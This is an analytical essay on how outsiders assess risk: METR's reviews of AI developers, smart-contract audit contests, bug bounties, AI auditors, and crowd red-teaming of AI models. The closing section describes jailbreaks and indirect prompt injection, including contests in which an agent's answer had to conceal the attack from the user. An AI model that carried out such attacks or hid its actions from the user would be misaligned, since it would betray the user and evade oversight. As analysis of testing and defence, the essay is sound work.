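| OpenAI inquiry, August | About 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files; conversations with nine researchers | Redact anything non-public, except a general description of the inquiry's scope and terms | No important redactions beyond those it noted; OpenAI allowed 30 direct excerpts of the agents' reasoning, while METR's private report had over 100 |
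| Review of Anthropic's argument about misalignment, October | The internal risk report | Veto the review or redact any part of it | None, and no change to the conclusions |
| Assessment of AI's effect on Anthropic's research, November | A private version of the risk report and extensive other non-public data | Redact anything non-public | Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative |

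Anthropic redacted nothing from the review based on a single document but a great deal from the assessment based on deep access. This may be hard to avoid, since an evaluator who sees more secrets has more it cannot publish. Deeper access can therefore make an evaluator's conclusions better informed but harder for readers to check.

In November, METR had the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its findings depended on what was missing. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. These disclosures meet one condition of Grossman and Milgrom's argument, because readers know that something is missing. But readers cannot assume that the missing evidence is bad news. Anthropic said it had removed information that could help other AI developers move faster, a reason that applies whether the evidence is alarming or reassuring.

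An evaluator that has read the full text can also say whether the redactions are reasonable. In March, METR (2026) read an unredacted report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work and judged Anthropic's redactions against four criteria. Readers still had to trust METR, but no longer had to rely only on Anthropic's word that the omissions were justified.

A veto can make published reviews misleading even if each one is honest, because the developer might block the harshest ones. Anthropic did allow METR to publish the critical October review, and its feedback led only to minor changes that didn't affect the conclusions. In another review, published in May, METR (2026) thought that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. These cases show that a developer with a lot of control will sometimes accept public criticism,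 but not what it would do if an evaluator's findings threatened the release of an important model.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators in the OpenAI inquiry, writes in a personal capacity that the evidence should be public (*Evidence about risk should be transparent*, 2026). Cotra thinks talk of "auditing" AI companies is premature, because they do not make standardised claims about risk that an auditor could confirm or refute. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. A company can report good scores on safety tests, but its training may just have taught the model to do well on them.

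Anthropic instead gives evaluators deep access and has them share evidence and reasoned conclusions with the public, so that it does not have to publish everything itself. This could work well for a factual question, such as whether a company tested the same version of a model that it released, because a trusted evaluator can check the records and answer yes or no. But when experts disagree about how to interpret the evidence, as they do about the risk of losing control of AI, a private evaluator's verdict is only one opinion, and other experts would need to see the evidence to challenge it.

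## What do smart-contract audit contests find, and what do they miss?

Cryptocurrency projects often open their code to outsiders before launch and pay anyone who finds a serious flaw. Experts can then check the evidence themselves, which they can seldom do when an evaluator works privately for an AI developer. Code4rena, the first platform for these audit contests, began in 2021 and published its reports, so researchers have years of results to study.

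### Why a bug is worth money

A smart contract is a program that runs on a blockchain, a public ledger kept by many computers. It can hold and pay out cryptocurrency without a bank or administrator. Smart contracts run exchanges and lending markets that together hold billions of dollars. If a contract pays the wrong person, the money usually can't be recovered.

*Demystifying Exploitable Bugs in Smart Contracts* (Zhang, Zhang et al.) describes a bug in a project called Redacted Cartel. Holders of its tokens could give other people an allowance to spend some of their tokens. The contract should have reduced the spender's allowance after each transfer, but a mistake in one line made it look up someone else's. If Alice had let Bob spend ten of her tokens, Eve could ask the contract to move zero tokens from Alice to Bob, and it would give Eve an allowance of ten as well. Several rounds of auditing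 missed this bug, and the researcher who reported it received $560,000.

Reported bugs are also fairly easy to verify. A researcher can run the attack on a private copy of the contract and show how much money an attacker could steal.

### From frozen code to final report

Sherlock, another contest platform, asks a project to freeze its code three days before a contest and list the parts that researchers should examine. The project funds the prize pool in advance. The contest lasts about three days for 500 lines of code and 38 days for 6,000. Researchers work alone or in teams and submit a report on each bug they find.

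Judges then reject invalid reports, group duplicates and decide how severe each bug is. CodeHawks treats two reports as duplicates if they describe bugs with the same root cause. If one researcher realises that a missing check could let a thief take users' money, and another thinks it causes only small rounding errors, they have found the same bug. On Code4rena, the judge could give the weaker report a quarter, half or three-quarters of the normal credit.

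Sherlock double-checks the decisions during an "escalation period" of 48 to 72 hours. The project meanwhile fixes the bugs, a reviewer checks the fixes, and the platform issues a final report. Sherlock advises projects to allow two or three weeks between the end of a contest and their launch.

### How a prize pool is divided

Under Code4rena's original formula, a high-severity bug was worth 10 shares of the pool and a medium-severity bug was worth 3. If *n* people found the same bug, each received the bug's shares multiplied by 0.9^(*n* − 1)/*n*. A person who alone found a high-severity bug got 10 shares, but two finders got 4.5 each and three got 2.7 each. Cantina's *Prize-pot Distribution* gives the same figures for its own contests. Code4rena also added 30% to the shares of whoever wrote the best report on each bug.

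Code4rena's *Historical info* shows how an audit contest for a project called Numoen divided its main prize pool. The pool was 42,500 USDC, a digital currency designed to be worth one dollar per unit. Researchers found one high-severity bug and six medium-severity ones, which together earned about 31.4 shares, so each share was worth about $1,355.

| Bug | Finders | Shares for each finder | Payment to each finder |
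|---|---|---|---|
| High severity | 1 | 13 | $17,616 |
| Medium (two bugs) | 1 each | 3.9 | $5,285 |
| Medium (two bugs) | 2 each | 1.755 and 1.35 | $2,378 and $1,829 |
| Medium | 3 | 1.053, 0.81 and 0.405 | $1,427, $1,098 and $549 |
| Medium | 5 | 0.512 for one, 0.394 for the others | $693 for one, $533 for the others |

The researcher who found the high-severity bug also found two of the medium-severity ones and received 59% of the main pool. Someone whose report earned half credit received the 0.405 shares.

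The 0.9 in the formula is meant to stop people from submitting the same bug under several names. A lone finder who does this gets 9 shares instead of 10. But Electisec argues in a blog post that this deterrent does not always work. If a rival has already reported the bug, one report earns 4.5 shares, while two reports under different names earn two-thirds of 8.1, or 5.4. Code4rena later lowered the factor to 0.85, according to its *Awarding*. Submitting twice still pays more in that case, but the gain is smaller, from 4.25 shares to about 4.8.

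The formula gives people a financial incentive to look where others don't. In one of Code4rena's sample results, a high-severity bug earned its only finder $4,799. Nineteen people reported another, and most of those who received full credit earned $17 each.

### Paying one reviewer whatever happens

Sherlock tries to make sure at least one strong researcher examines the code by paying a lead reviewer a fixed 7,500 to 12,500 USDC a week, depending on their ranking. The lead also competes for prizes, helps with judging and checks the project's fixes. A lead who finishes outside the top ten loses a quarter of the fixed pay, which goes to someone who found more of the bugs and can check the fixes in the lead's place. A lead can also lose some or all of that quarter by approving a fix that introduces a critical flaw.

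Sherlock uses the same 0.9 formula as the original Code4rena contests but makes a high-severity bug worth five times as much as a medium one. It pays nothing for minor bugs. It receives hundreds of invalid reports in every contest, so it withholds prizes from anyone who has fewer than two valid reports or whose lifetime share of valid reports is below 20%.

The client has no veto over the results. Sherlock's judges welcome the project's advice but can reach a final decision without it. In the early Code4rena contests that Zhang and colleagues studied, the project's developers met with the judges to confirm bugs and decide how serious they were. Developers know how their code is meant to work, but they also have a reason to play down its flaws.

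### What the contests found

Code4rena's contests found many bugs that software tools of the time could not. Zhang and colleagues studied 462 high-severity bugs from 113 Code4rena contests and 54 bugs from reports on contracts already in use, all from 2021 and 2022. After they excluded bugs that an ordinary malicious user could not exploit, 341 contest bugs remained. Of these, 79.5% were of kinds that none of 37 existing tools and methods could detect. The share was the same for the bugs in contracts already in use.

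The tools mostly looked for general mistakes that can occur in any contract. Many of the contest bugs broke rules specific to one project, such as how it should calculate interest, and a tool cannot check a rule that nobody has given it. In *Smart Contract and DeFi Security*, Chaliasos, Charalambous and colleagues ran five tools on contracts that had suffered 127 major attacks and found that the tools could have prevented 8% of them.

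The 113 contests offered $6.7 million in prizes, or about $14,500 per high-severity bug, though the prizes also covered less serious bugs. Over its lifetime, Code4rena ran more than 512 audits and found 1,607 high-severity bugs, according to API Evangelist's *Code4rena*. That is about three per audit, in code that its owners thought was nearly ready to launch.

Larger crowds helped less than one might expect. Consensys Diligence's *Diving deep into Audit Contests Analytics and Economics* analysed about three years of Code4rena reports. The number of people credited with findings in a typical contest nearly doubled, but the smallest group that could have found every bug stayed the same size. In theory, projects could have hired that group instead of running a contest, but nobody can identify it in advance.

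Consensys Diligence also ranked the researchers by their results. Removing the top researchers from a contest lost the most value, but the others still found bugs that the top researchers had missed. On average, bugs that only one particular top-ten researcher had found made up about 9% of the value of a contest's findings. This figure is probably too high because it excludes contests in which that researcher was credited with nothing. Even so, it suggests that a contest often misses something when a top researcher doesn't take part, and most contests cannot require any of them to.

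### Are contests better than audit firms?

Sherlock's *When Audits Go Head-to-Head* (2024) reports that its contests found, on average, three times as many issues as conventional firms that audited the same code. In one comparison, for a project called Tokemak, Sherlock found more than three times as many issues as the firm Halborn in nearly half the time. In another, for Index Coop, Sherlock found nine issues, two of them serious, and accused the firm ABDK of labelling problems with comments in the code as "major".

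Sherlock sells audits and chose which comparisons to publish, and finding more issues doesn't necessarily make an audit better. Luna Tong of Zellic, the security firm that bought Code4rena in 2024, argues that such comparisons almost always mislead. In *Choosing an Audit Competition*, Tong points out that whoever audits first finds the easy bugs, that firms use different severity scales, and that two audits of one project may cover different versions of its code.

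Tong also describes how platforms inflate their numbers. One claimed 573 participants in a contest, but only 58 had submitted a valid finding. Another claimed 248 high-severity findings in a contest with a $60,000 pool. A pool that size usually covers about 3,000 lines of code, which would mean a high-severity finding every 12 lines. Tong was competing with these platforms, but customers can check these numbers when a platform publishes its results.

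Firms' audits have gaps too. Zellic, which sells them, says that its auditors have limited time and sometimes give low priority to minor problems in less important parts of the code. *On The Limitations of Audit Competitions* (Len, 2024) recommends spending at most half the initial security budget on a contest, with a firm reviewing the design beforehand and checking the fixes and the whole system afterwards. Len's employer, Runtime Verification, sells that kind of audit, but Sherlock similarly advises starting with a small team that works closely with the developers, then running a contest on the improved code.

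### When nobody finds a serious bug

A clean result from a contest is hard to interpret, partly because contests pay participants so little when nobody finds a serious bug. Under Code4rena's standard terms at the time, as described in Tong's *Code4rena will run audit contests for free*, the client got back 96% of the prize pool if nobody found a high- or medium-severity bug. With a $100,000 pool, the three participants with the best reports on minor issues would have shared $4,000, and everyone else would have earned nothing.

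Code4rena used to pay more when nobody found a serious bug. In many contests before 2025, it divided the main pool in such cases among everyone who had written a satisfactory report on minor issues. In one example, the best of these reports earned $18,342. That rule at least rewarded people who had read the code closely and found nothing badly wrong.

Refunds appeal to clients. Tong says they have become more or less standard in the industry, although they generally reduce turnout among researchers and can reduce the number of bugs found. The effect on turnout may be strongest for code that has already had several good audits, because researchers have the smallest chance of a prize there. A clean result may then mean either that the code was sound or that few good researchers thought it worth their time.

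Refunds also give the client a financial interest in how judges rate a bug. If a judge downgrades the only medium-severity bug to low, the client recovers nearly the whole pool. The Ethereum Foundation's *Ethereum Fusaka Audit Competition* offered up to $2 million, depending on the most severe bug found. The pool would be $50,000 if that bug was low severity, $200,000 if it was medium and $500,000 if it was high. Rating one bug high instead of medium could add $300,000 to the pool.

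Judges can make mistakes in either direction. The security firm OpenZeppelin (2026) reviewed a set of bugs from past contests that others had used to test AI. It concluded that at least four of the bugs labelled high severity could not be exploited in practice.

### Uneven effort and the burden on developers

Researchers choose which parts of the code to read. Len expects them to look for the kinds of serious bug they know best and then move on to another contest. Parts that seem unlikely to contain such a bug may get little attention, and the final report may not show which parts those were. In August 2024, when he wrote, the five main platforms were running ten contests at once. The best researchers could not examine all ten properly, so some projects may have attracted mostly beginners.

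Large prizes attract talent. One researcher won more than $500,000 of the $1.1 million pool in a contest for the blockchain project zkSync. But when many people report the same minor bug, they have sometimes earned less than a dollar each.

Contests also take up developers' time. A lead developer told Len that answering researchers' questions took most of the working day for the first two weeks of a contest. Judges do much of the work of sorting reports for developers, who may receive hundreds or thousands of them.

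### Do attackers still get in?

The best measure of audit contests would be how often attackers later steal funds by exploiting code that passed one. There seems to be no published figure. The number of contests is known, but calculating the rate would also require tracing each theft to specific code, then checking whether that code had been in a contest and whether it had changed since. Zhang and colleagues counted 28 attacks in the first half of 2022, with losses of $265 million, but they give no rate for code that had passed a contest.

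Attackers tended to exploit different weaknesses from the ones contest researchers found. Among the bugs that tools could not detect, accounting errors were the most common in contests. In contracts already in use, the most common were ways to manipulate the prices a contract relies on and ways to gain powers that a user should not have. Contests may be worse at finding these two kinds of bug, or they may remove so many accounting errors that attackers have to try something else.

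An audit contest covers only one version of the code. Sherlock says that many real failures come from changes that projects make after an audit. Fixes for the bugs found in a contest can also introduce new ones, so Sherlock recommends another, usually smaller, contest if the lead reviewer would need more than a day to check the fixes. A project that wants Sherlock's optional cover for losses should change little besides these fixes before launch. Users of a project that "passed an audit contest" should therefore check whether it is running the code that researchers examined.

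### AI auditors

AI agents can now find many of the bugs that earlier tools could not. In February 2026, OpenAI and two cryptocurrency companies, Paradigm and OtterSec, released EVMbench, a test of 120 bugs from 40 Code4rena audits. The best agent found 45.6% of them. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) tried 26 combinations of models, settings and supporting software, and the best found 47.5%.

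Some of these agents may have been repeating answers from their training data. About 36 of the 40 audits took place before August 2025, and many of the models came out months later, so that data may have included the published reports. Other researchers deliberately use the reports to train AI auditors, which compete with the contests. *On the Shoulders of Giants* (2026) calls the reports an ideal source of data for training and testing these auditors.

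To rule out memory, Peng and colleagues also tested agents on 22 real attacks that happened after the models' release. The best agent found 65% of the flaws, so memory cannot explain all of the agents' success, although these flaws may have been easier to find than those in the contests. No agent carried out a complete, profitable attack in 110 attempts. But Anthropic, using a different test, reported that AI agents had built working attacks, worth $4.6 million in total, on contracts that real attackers had robbed after the models' training data ended.

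Newer models do considerably better. In November 2026, Mansouri's *AI Smart Contract Audit* reported a test on eight audits that his firm, Dedaub, had completed before it began using AI. Six were of contracts in Solidity, the most common language for smart contracts. In June, the typical agent had found 23% of the serious bugs that human auditors had found in those six. A few months later, the typical agent found 45%, and Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each given a single short instruction, beat the most elaborate systems from June.

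Across the eight audits, the agents together found 6 of the 8 critical bugs and 11 of the 14 high-severity ones, but only 15 of the 39 medium ones. The bugs they missed were often in a project's accounting or in rules specific to that project. The agents also found 16 serious bugs that the human auditors had missed, though none was critical. Mansouri concludes that AI alone is not yet enough for an audit. He works for a firm that sells audits, his sample was small, and he ran each agent only once. He also did not measure how well auditors do when they use AI, as Dedaub's auditors now do.

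AI costs far less than a contest. A single prompt to a leading model cost $13 to $22 per 10,000 lines of code, and the most expensive system cost about $756. At Tong's rate of $60,000 for 3,000 lines, a contest for 10,000 lines would need a prize pool of about $200,000. It is unclear how far contest prizes have fallen as a result, but projects now have little reason to pay people to find bugs that an AI agent would catch for $20.

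Code4rena had anticipated this with its "bot races". In the first hour of a contest, automated tools competed to produce the best report, and researchers could not earn prizes for anything in the winning report. Nethermind, another security company, has gone further with AgentArena, a contest between AI agents. Nethermind's *Reward Distribution* starts a high-severity bug at 16 points and subtracts one point for each duplicate. Sherlock and Zellic have also launched their own AI auditors.

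Cheap AI reports can make judging harder. Cecuro (2026) reported in March that five agents using a general-purpose model had submitted 93 findings on the code in three live contests, none of them valid. Cecuro sells a specialised AI auditor, so it had an interest in that result. In Mansouri's later test, more than half of each agent's ten most severe findings either appeared in the human report or were serious bugs that the human auditors had missed.

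Code4rena announced in 2026 that it would close, and Immunefi, a rival, agreed to take on its clients and researchers, according to AMBCrypto's *Immunefi takes over Code4rena’s ‘wardens’*. There is no good evidence that AI caused the closure. Zellic had already stopped charging platform fees. Tong had argued that contest software was simple to build and that contests made more sense as a public good, which Zellic could support with profits from its private audits.

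Attackers can use the same AI tools. Anthropic's researchers had two models search 2,849 recently launched contracts with no known flaws. Each model found two new flaws, and the resulting attacks were worth $3,694. One model's search cost $3,476, or about $1.22 a contract. At that price, it can be worth attacking projects that were once too small to bother with. Chaliasos writes in *The Year Finding and Exploiting Bugs Became Cheap* (2026) that total losses have not fallen and that attacks on smaller projects are rising sharply.

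AI can also help auditors show that code is sound, work that contests hardly pay for. *Auditing in the age of (good enough) AI* (Dahlgren, 2026) describes how the security firm Trail of Bits prepared to audit Miden, a system that runs programs and produces cryptographic proof that it ran them correctly. Over six months, the firm's AI agents built tools for examining Miden's code, which helped uncover a flaw that would have let an attacker forge signatures and steal users' money. The agents' work also produced 95 computer-checked proofs that parts of Miden's core library behave as specified. Such a proof can rule out a whole class of errors, but it covers only the property that someone wrote down, so it could miss a mistake in the specification itself. Under the usual contest rules, a researcher who had produced all 95 proofs without finding a bug would have earned almost nothing.

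## What do software bug bounties buy?

An audit contest ends after a few days or weeks, but a bug bounty can stay open for as long as people use the software. The owner publishes the rewards and says which systems outsiders may attack. Anyone who finds a flaw can report it, and the owner decides whether the report is valid and how much to pay. The industry calls the people who submit these reports hackers.

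A bounty normally pays only the first person to find a bug, while a contest divides the money among everyone who finds it. Until the owner fixes the bug, other hackers may spend days finding it again and earn nothing. *Hacking for good* (Sridhar and Ng, 2021) reports that a fix typically took about 52 days on the bounty platform HackerOne.

Suppose a hacker spends 40 hours looking for a flaw that pays a $2,000 bounty, with an even chance of finding one. If there is a one-in-four chance that somebody else has already reported it, and only the first report is paid, the expected payment is $750, or about $19 an hour. The software's owner pays nothing for unsuccessful searches, which keeps bounties cheap, but usually doesn't learn about those searches.

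### The effect of a higher reward

The elasticity of supply is the percentage change in the quantity supplied divided by the percentage change in price. If the elasticity is constant at *η*, multiplying rewards by *k* multiplies the number of reports by *k*^*η*. At an elasticity of 0.2, doubling rewards increases reports by about 15% (2^0.2 ≈ 1.15).

A company that received 20 valid reports a month at $500 each would then receive about 23 at $1,000 each. Its monthly bill would rise from $10,000 to $23,000, so each of the three extra reports would cost more than $4,300. That is poor value if they are like the other 20, but a bargain if one of them describes a way into every customer's account.

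Sridhar and Ng estimated that the elasticity of monthly valid reports with respect to bounty size was 0.1 to 0.2 for the median programme on HackerOne. They used more than 3,800 observations from August 2014 to January 2020, from programmes that had received over 50,000 valid reports. They also included the programme's age, the company's revenue and industry, and several other factors in their estimates.

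Cause and effect can run both ways in such data. For example, a rush of reports can slow a company's fixes, and a platform that is doing well attracts more companies. Sridhar and Ng therefore used instrumental variables, outside factors that influence a supposed cause but should affect the result only through that cause. Their instrument for the number of new programmes was the number of data breaches disclosed in the previous nine months, because breaches may frighten companies into starting a bounty. For the time companies took to fix flaws, they used the fix time from three months earlier.

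Sridhar and Ng had no instrument for the bounty itself. If companies raise rewards when they receive fewer reports, higher rewards will look less effective than they are. Sridhar and Ng also lacked data on how serious the flaws were, and they think this probably led them to underestimate the elasticity.

### Google's reward increase

Google provided a cleaner test in July 2024, when it raised rewards that had barely changed since 2013. The maximum for its most sensitive services, which it calls Tier 0, rose from $31,337 to $101,010, while rewards for the lowest tier stayed the same. In *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (2025), Wang, Banchio and colleagues compared the 18 months before the increase with the six months after it. They worked at Google and used its records of 957 distinct vulnerabilities reported by 487 people.

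| Vulnerabilities | Per month before | Per month after | Elasticity | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | About 37 | About 50 | 0.21 | 0.09–0.45 |
| In Tier 0 services | 0.33 | 3.33 | 7.24 | 2.20–32.44 |
| In reports of exceptional quality ("high merit") | 1.50 | 5.66 | 2.16 | 0.70–9.00 |

The overall elasticity is close to the HackerOne estimate. The response in Tier 0 was far larger, but its size is very uncertain because it is based on about six vulnerabilities before the increase and 20 after. Across all services, the elasticity was only 0.26 for attacks that Google's reviewers rated high or critical in severity. The higher rewards seem to have changed where people looked and how well they wrote up their findings more than how many severe attacks they found.

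Some of the increase may have had other causes. In October 2024 Google launched a separate bounty for its Cloud services, with its own publicity. When Wang and colleagues left out Cloud vulnerabilities, the overall increase disappeared, but Tier 0 and high-merit reports still increased. They also did not know how many flaws Google's software contained at any time. In two other Google programmes, whose price lists had not changed, there was no significant increase in vulnerabilities. But the average payment in those programmes rose by 76%, so average payments, which the elasticities are based on, partly reflect which flaws people happened to find.

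Hackers who had reported to Google before the increase found fewer vulnerabilities overall afterwards, but more in Tier 0 and more with high merit. They may have been able to find these all along and decided that the search was now worth their time. The number of newcomers hardly changed, but a small group of them were unusually productive. Wang and colleagues could not tell whether these people were more experienced, worked harder for the higher rewards or had switched from other companies' programmes, in which case those companies lost some of what Google gained.

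Wang and colleagues suggest that there are two kinds of hacker, which would help reconcile their results with the HackerOne study. Some find flaws while using a product at work or as a hobby, and report them if the payment covers the trouble. Others hunt for a living and choose work that pays well. The first group is larger, so the total number of reports responds little to price even if the professionals respond strongly. HackerOne's programme managers similarly told Sridhar and Ng that beginners wanted experience and cared little about price, but the best hackers cared more. The median bounty in that study was $367, which is unlikely to persuade a professional to spend weeks on a difficult search.

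Even a small company can get ordinary bug reports by offering a modest bounty. A software owner who wants outsiders to look for the flaws a well-funded attacker would seek probably has to pay professional rates.

### Old programmes and new ones

Hackers tend to find the easy flaws first, so a programme receives fewer valid reports as it ages. Sridhar and Ng found that programmes at the 75th percentile of age received about 2.6 fewer valid reports a month than those at the 25th, other things being equal. That is a large drop, since the median programme received four. They suggest that owners can limit the decline by letting hackers attack more of their software.

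Maillart and colleagues (2017) studied public programmes on HackerOne and found that rewards did not grow fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty of finding flaws. Hackers therefore tended to move to newly launched programmes, according to the summary of the study in *Banishing Misaligned Incentives for Validating Reports in Bug-Bounty Platforms* (Laszka, Zhao and Grossklags, 2016). If the next flaw takes ten hours to find in a new programme and 50 in an old one, the old one has to pay five times as much per flaw to compete.

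Sridhar and Ng examined how much new bug bounty programmes reduce the number of reports that existing ones receive. A simple comparison could mislead, because companies may join a platform when its existing programmes are getting plenty of reports. Using data breaches as an instrumental variable to address this, they found no statistically significant effect, but their estimate was too imprecise to rule one out.

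Maillart and colleagues also found that the number of bugs grew faster than the number of hackers enrolled. That is a reason to let in as many people as possible, but a larger crowd also sends in more bad reports.

### Who pays to check bad reports?

HackerOne said that 54% of submissions were invalid before it began trying to improve their quality in 2015. On Bugcrowd, 34.5% of submissions to public programmes were invalid between January 2013 and June 2015. Laszka and colleagues, who cite both figures, built a model to explain why hackers submit so many reports without checking them.

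In the model, a hacker spends time *t* searching and finds *D*(*t*) possible flaws, of which a fraction *Φ* are real. The hacker can then spend time *v* checking them before reporting. If the owner pays a bounty *b* for each real flaw and the hacker values time at *W* an hour, the hacker's net gain is

*bΦD*(*t*) − *W*(*t* + *v*)

Checking takes time and brings in no extra money, so the most profitable choice is to do none (*v* = 0). Suppose a hacker has ten possible flaws, three of them real and worth $500 each. The hacker earns $1,500 whether they report all ten or spend a day weeding out the seven false ones first, so they leave that job to the owner's engineers.

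HackerOne lets owners refuse reports from people whose past reports were too often invalid, or limit how many reports each person can send in a given period. The company said these measures together had reduced the share of invalid reports to around 25%. The measures can also make owners lose some valid reports, because some hackers stop taking part and others spend too long double-checking. Laszka and colleagues propose rewarding hackers directly for checking their findings. They reject the older idea of charging hackers for the cost of processing their reports, because it would deter many people.

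Owners can also invite only selected hackers. By the time of Sridhar and Ng's study, 79% of HackerOne's programmes were invitation-only. Public programmes engaged 3.5 times as many hackers on average, but received roughly ten times as many invalid reports.

### Why curl stopped paying

AI made it much easier to write a plausible bug report without checking it. This affected curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet that has perhaps 30 billion installations. Its bounty opened in 2019 and paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. In earlier years, over 15% of reports described real vulnerabilities, but in 2025 fewer than 5% did.

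Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, wrote in July 2025 that each report typically occupied three or four people for 30 minutes to three hours, according to the website CoClaw. With one real vulnerability in every 20 reports, each real vulnerability took 30 to 240 hours of work.

Stenberg tried asking people to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting it, according to the news site LWN. He also banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. This also weakens any rule based on a hacker's past accuracy, unless the owner restricts new accounts.

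At the end of January 2026, curl stopped paying for reports. Stenberg suspected money was a large part of the problem. He preferred ending the bounty to charging a fee for each report, because international payments and refunds would create more work and a fee would deter some people with real findings.

The reports kept coming, but they got much better. *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) reported in April that curl was receiving them at about twice the 2025 rate and confirming 15% to 16% as vulnerabilities. These figures imply at least six times as many confirmed vulnerabilities a month as in 2025, although curl paid no rewards. Almost every report showed signs of AI use.

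Ending the bounty may have driven away people who hoped to profit from junk reports. But AI tools were also improving, and people from more than 20 other projects told Stenberg that they had seen the same trend. Both elasticity studies used data from before these tools existed, so they estimate how hackers respond to price when finding a flaw takes a lot of skilled work. If AI does most of that work, reports can increase even when the price falls to zero.

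### Too many reports to fix

By the spring of 2026, many open-source projects needed more help checking and fixing flaws than finding them. HackerOne's Internet Bug Bounty, a shared fund for open-source software, gave 80% of each reward to the finder and 20% to the project. HackerOne (2026) stopped accepting new submissions to it on 27 March, explaining that AI had shifted the balance between finding flaws and fixing them. Node.js, a widely used system for running web software, lost its funding for rewards as a result and paused its own bounty (Node.js, *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding*).

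Large companies restricted their programmes too. In July, GitHub, which hosts software projects, split its bounty into public and private schemes (Hale 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). In August, Apple capped open reports after unchecked AI findings flooded its queue (Ticong 2026, *Apple Caps Bug-Bounty Reports After AI Slop Flood*).

On 1 October, Google suspended its open-source bounty until 2027, saying that the vast majority of the automated submissions it received were invalid (Poireault, 2026, *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*). Google was still paying for reports and curl was not, so the difference in report quality fits Stenberg's suspicion about money. Two cases are not enough to establish it, especially since they involve different software and months.

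Demand for bounties has not collapsed. HackerOne's chief executive, Kara Sprague, said that payments to hackers were 26% higher in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier (Zorz, 2026, *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO*). She expects routine findings to earn less, but thinks people still have an advantage over AI in finding flaws that depend on how a business operates, such as a refund process that a customer can abuse. She has a commercial interest in that view, because HackerOne built its business on human hackers.

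### What no reports can mean

In July 2026, curl's maintainers took a month off from vulnerability reports and received almost none (Stenberg, 2026, *What the bliss taught us*). The low number of reports is not evidence of how secure curl was, because the maintainers had asked people not to report.

The next quiet period is harder to interpret. Curl reopened to reports in August, and in his weekly email of 14 August 2026, Stenberg called their frequency "rather low". The fixes made in the spring might have removed most of the flaws that current AI tools can find, or hackers might have moved on to other projects. Earlier research doesn't show which is more likely. Laszka and colleagues describe one study of 1,675 vulnerabilities that found little or no sign that software was running out of them, and another that found strong evidence that they were running out in the oldest code of the OpenBSD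 operating system.

A clean result from one good search is weak evidence as well. Anthropic's AI model Mythos found a single low-severity problem in its first scan of curl. Soon afterwards, Stenberg wrote that curl had twelve confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for publication, a record for the project. He reported eighteen in his weekly email of 12 June 2026.

An outsider would have to know how many capable people looked for bugs to judge what an absence of reports means. Suppose there is an even chance that a piece of software contains one serious flaw, and that each skilled hacker who examines it has a 20% chance of finding the flaw. If ten hackers search independently, the chance that they all miss it is 0.8^10, or about 11%. So if the owner receives no reports, the probability that the flaw exists falls from 50% to about 10% if ten hackers looked, falls to 44% if only one looked, and stays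 at 50% if nobody did.

The ten searches also have to differ from one another. Ten people who run the same AI model on the same code may find little more than one person. Sprague makes a similar point about models trained on similar data, and Stenberg noticed that curl now easily gets very detailed duplicate reports.

Owners also rarely know the figure that the example sets at 20%. Laszka and colleagues describe an experiment in which 30 people reviewed a small web application containing seven known vulnerabilities. Nobody found all seven, but a random half of the group had about a 95% chance of collectively finding them all. The experimenters could calculate this because they knew which flaws were there and who had looked. A bounty owner could learn something similar by planting harmless flaws in a test copy and seeing how many hackers reported them. The owner would also need to know which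 parts of the software people had examined and whether the code had changed since.

A steady flow of minor reports can be more reassuring than no reports, because it shows that people are looking. Hackers have reported dozens of flaws in curl since its last high-severity vulnerability, which the project published in October 2023. Their failure to find another high-severity flaw is some evidence that such flaws are rare or hard to find, though hackers who are good at finding minor flaws may not be good at finding severe ones.

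Even a thorough search produces no report if the finder keeps the flaw secret. Brokers pay far more than bounties do for some kinds of flaw, and may resell them to people who want to exploit them. *Crowdsourcing from Hackers*, a theoretical study, models hackers who can either report a flaw or exploit it. In the model, a bounty persuades some of them to report and improves security overall, but those who still prefer to attack may search harder because they face more competition.

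One proposed design would make a lack of reports more informative. The reward rises steadily until somebody reports a valid flaw, then returns to its starting level. If a $100,000 reward has gone unclaimed for months, skilled hackers who know about it probably expect that finding a flaw would cost them more than that, or have a better offer from someone else. Laszka and colleagues note that the early versions of this design did not fully deal with invalid reports, which would probably increase as the reward grew.

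## Can contests and bounties measure the safety of AI models?

AI companies also pay crowds to attack their models. Many attackers try jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to give help its safeguards should block. Others try indirect prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in an email, web page or file that an AI agent will read while working for someone else. Contests have collected thousands of successful attacks, but the totals are weak evidence of how safe a model is.

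Ordinary bug bounties increasingly cover AI too. HackerOne's *Hacker-Powered Security Report* (2025) counted 1,121 programmes that included AI systems or received a valid report about one in the year to June 2025. That was 270% more than the year before. Security flaws accounted for 65% of the growth in valid AI reports, and safety problems such as misuse accounted for the other 35%.

### The main contests and bounties

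Gray Swan, a security firm that tests models for leading developers, held its first public contest in the autumn of 2024, with 631 participants and $40,000 in prizes. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a much larger contest that Gray Swan held with the UK AI Security Institute in the spring of 2025. Participants attacked 22 models in 44 simulated jobs without knowing which model was which. They could win prizes for the number of successful attacks, for speed and for being first. An AI system judged the attacks, and participants could appeal to experts from the British and American government institutes.

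*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a follow-up contest. In most of the contest's scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent's final answer also hid it from the user.

Anthropic paid people to look for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on many different harmful requests. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a two-month bounty on a prototype that used separate AI filters to screen questions and answers. Anthropic then opened a week-long demonstration of the technique to the public.

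| Test | Prize money | Participants | Effort | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's bounty on the prototype | Up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak | 183 active | More than 3,000 hours | No universal jailbreak |
| Anthropic's public demonstration, February 2025 | $55,000 | 339 who passed at least one question | About 3,700 hours | Four participants passed every question, one of them with a universal jailbreak |
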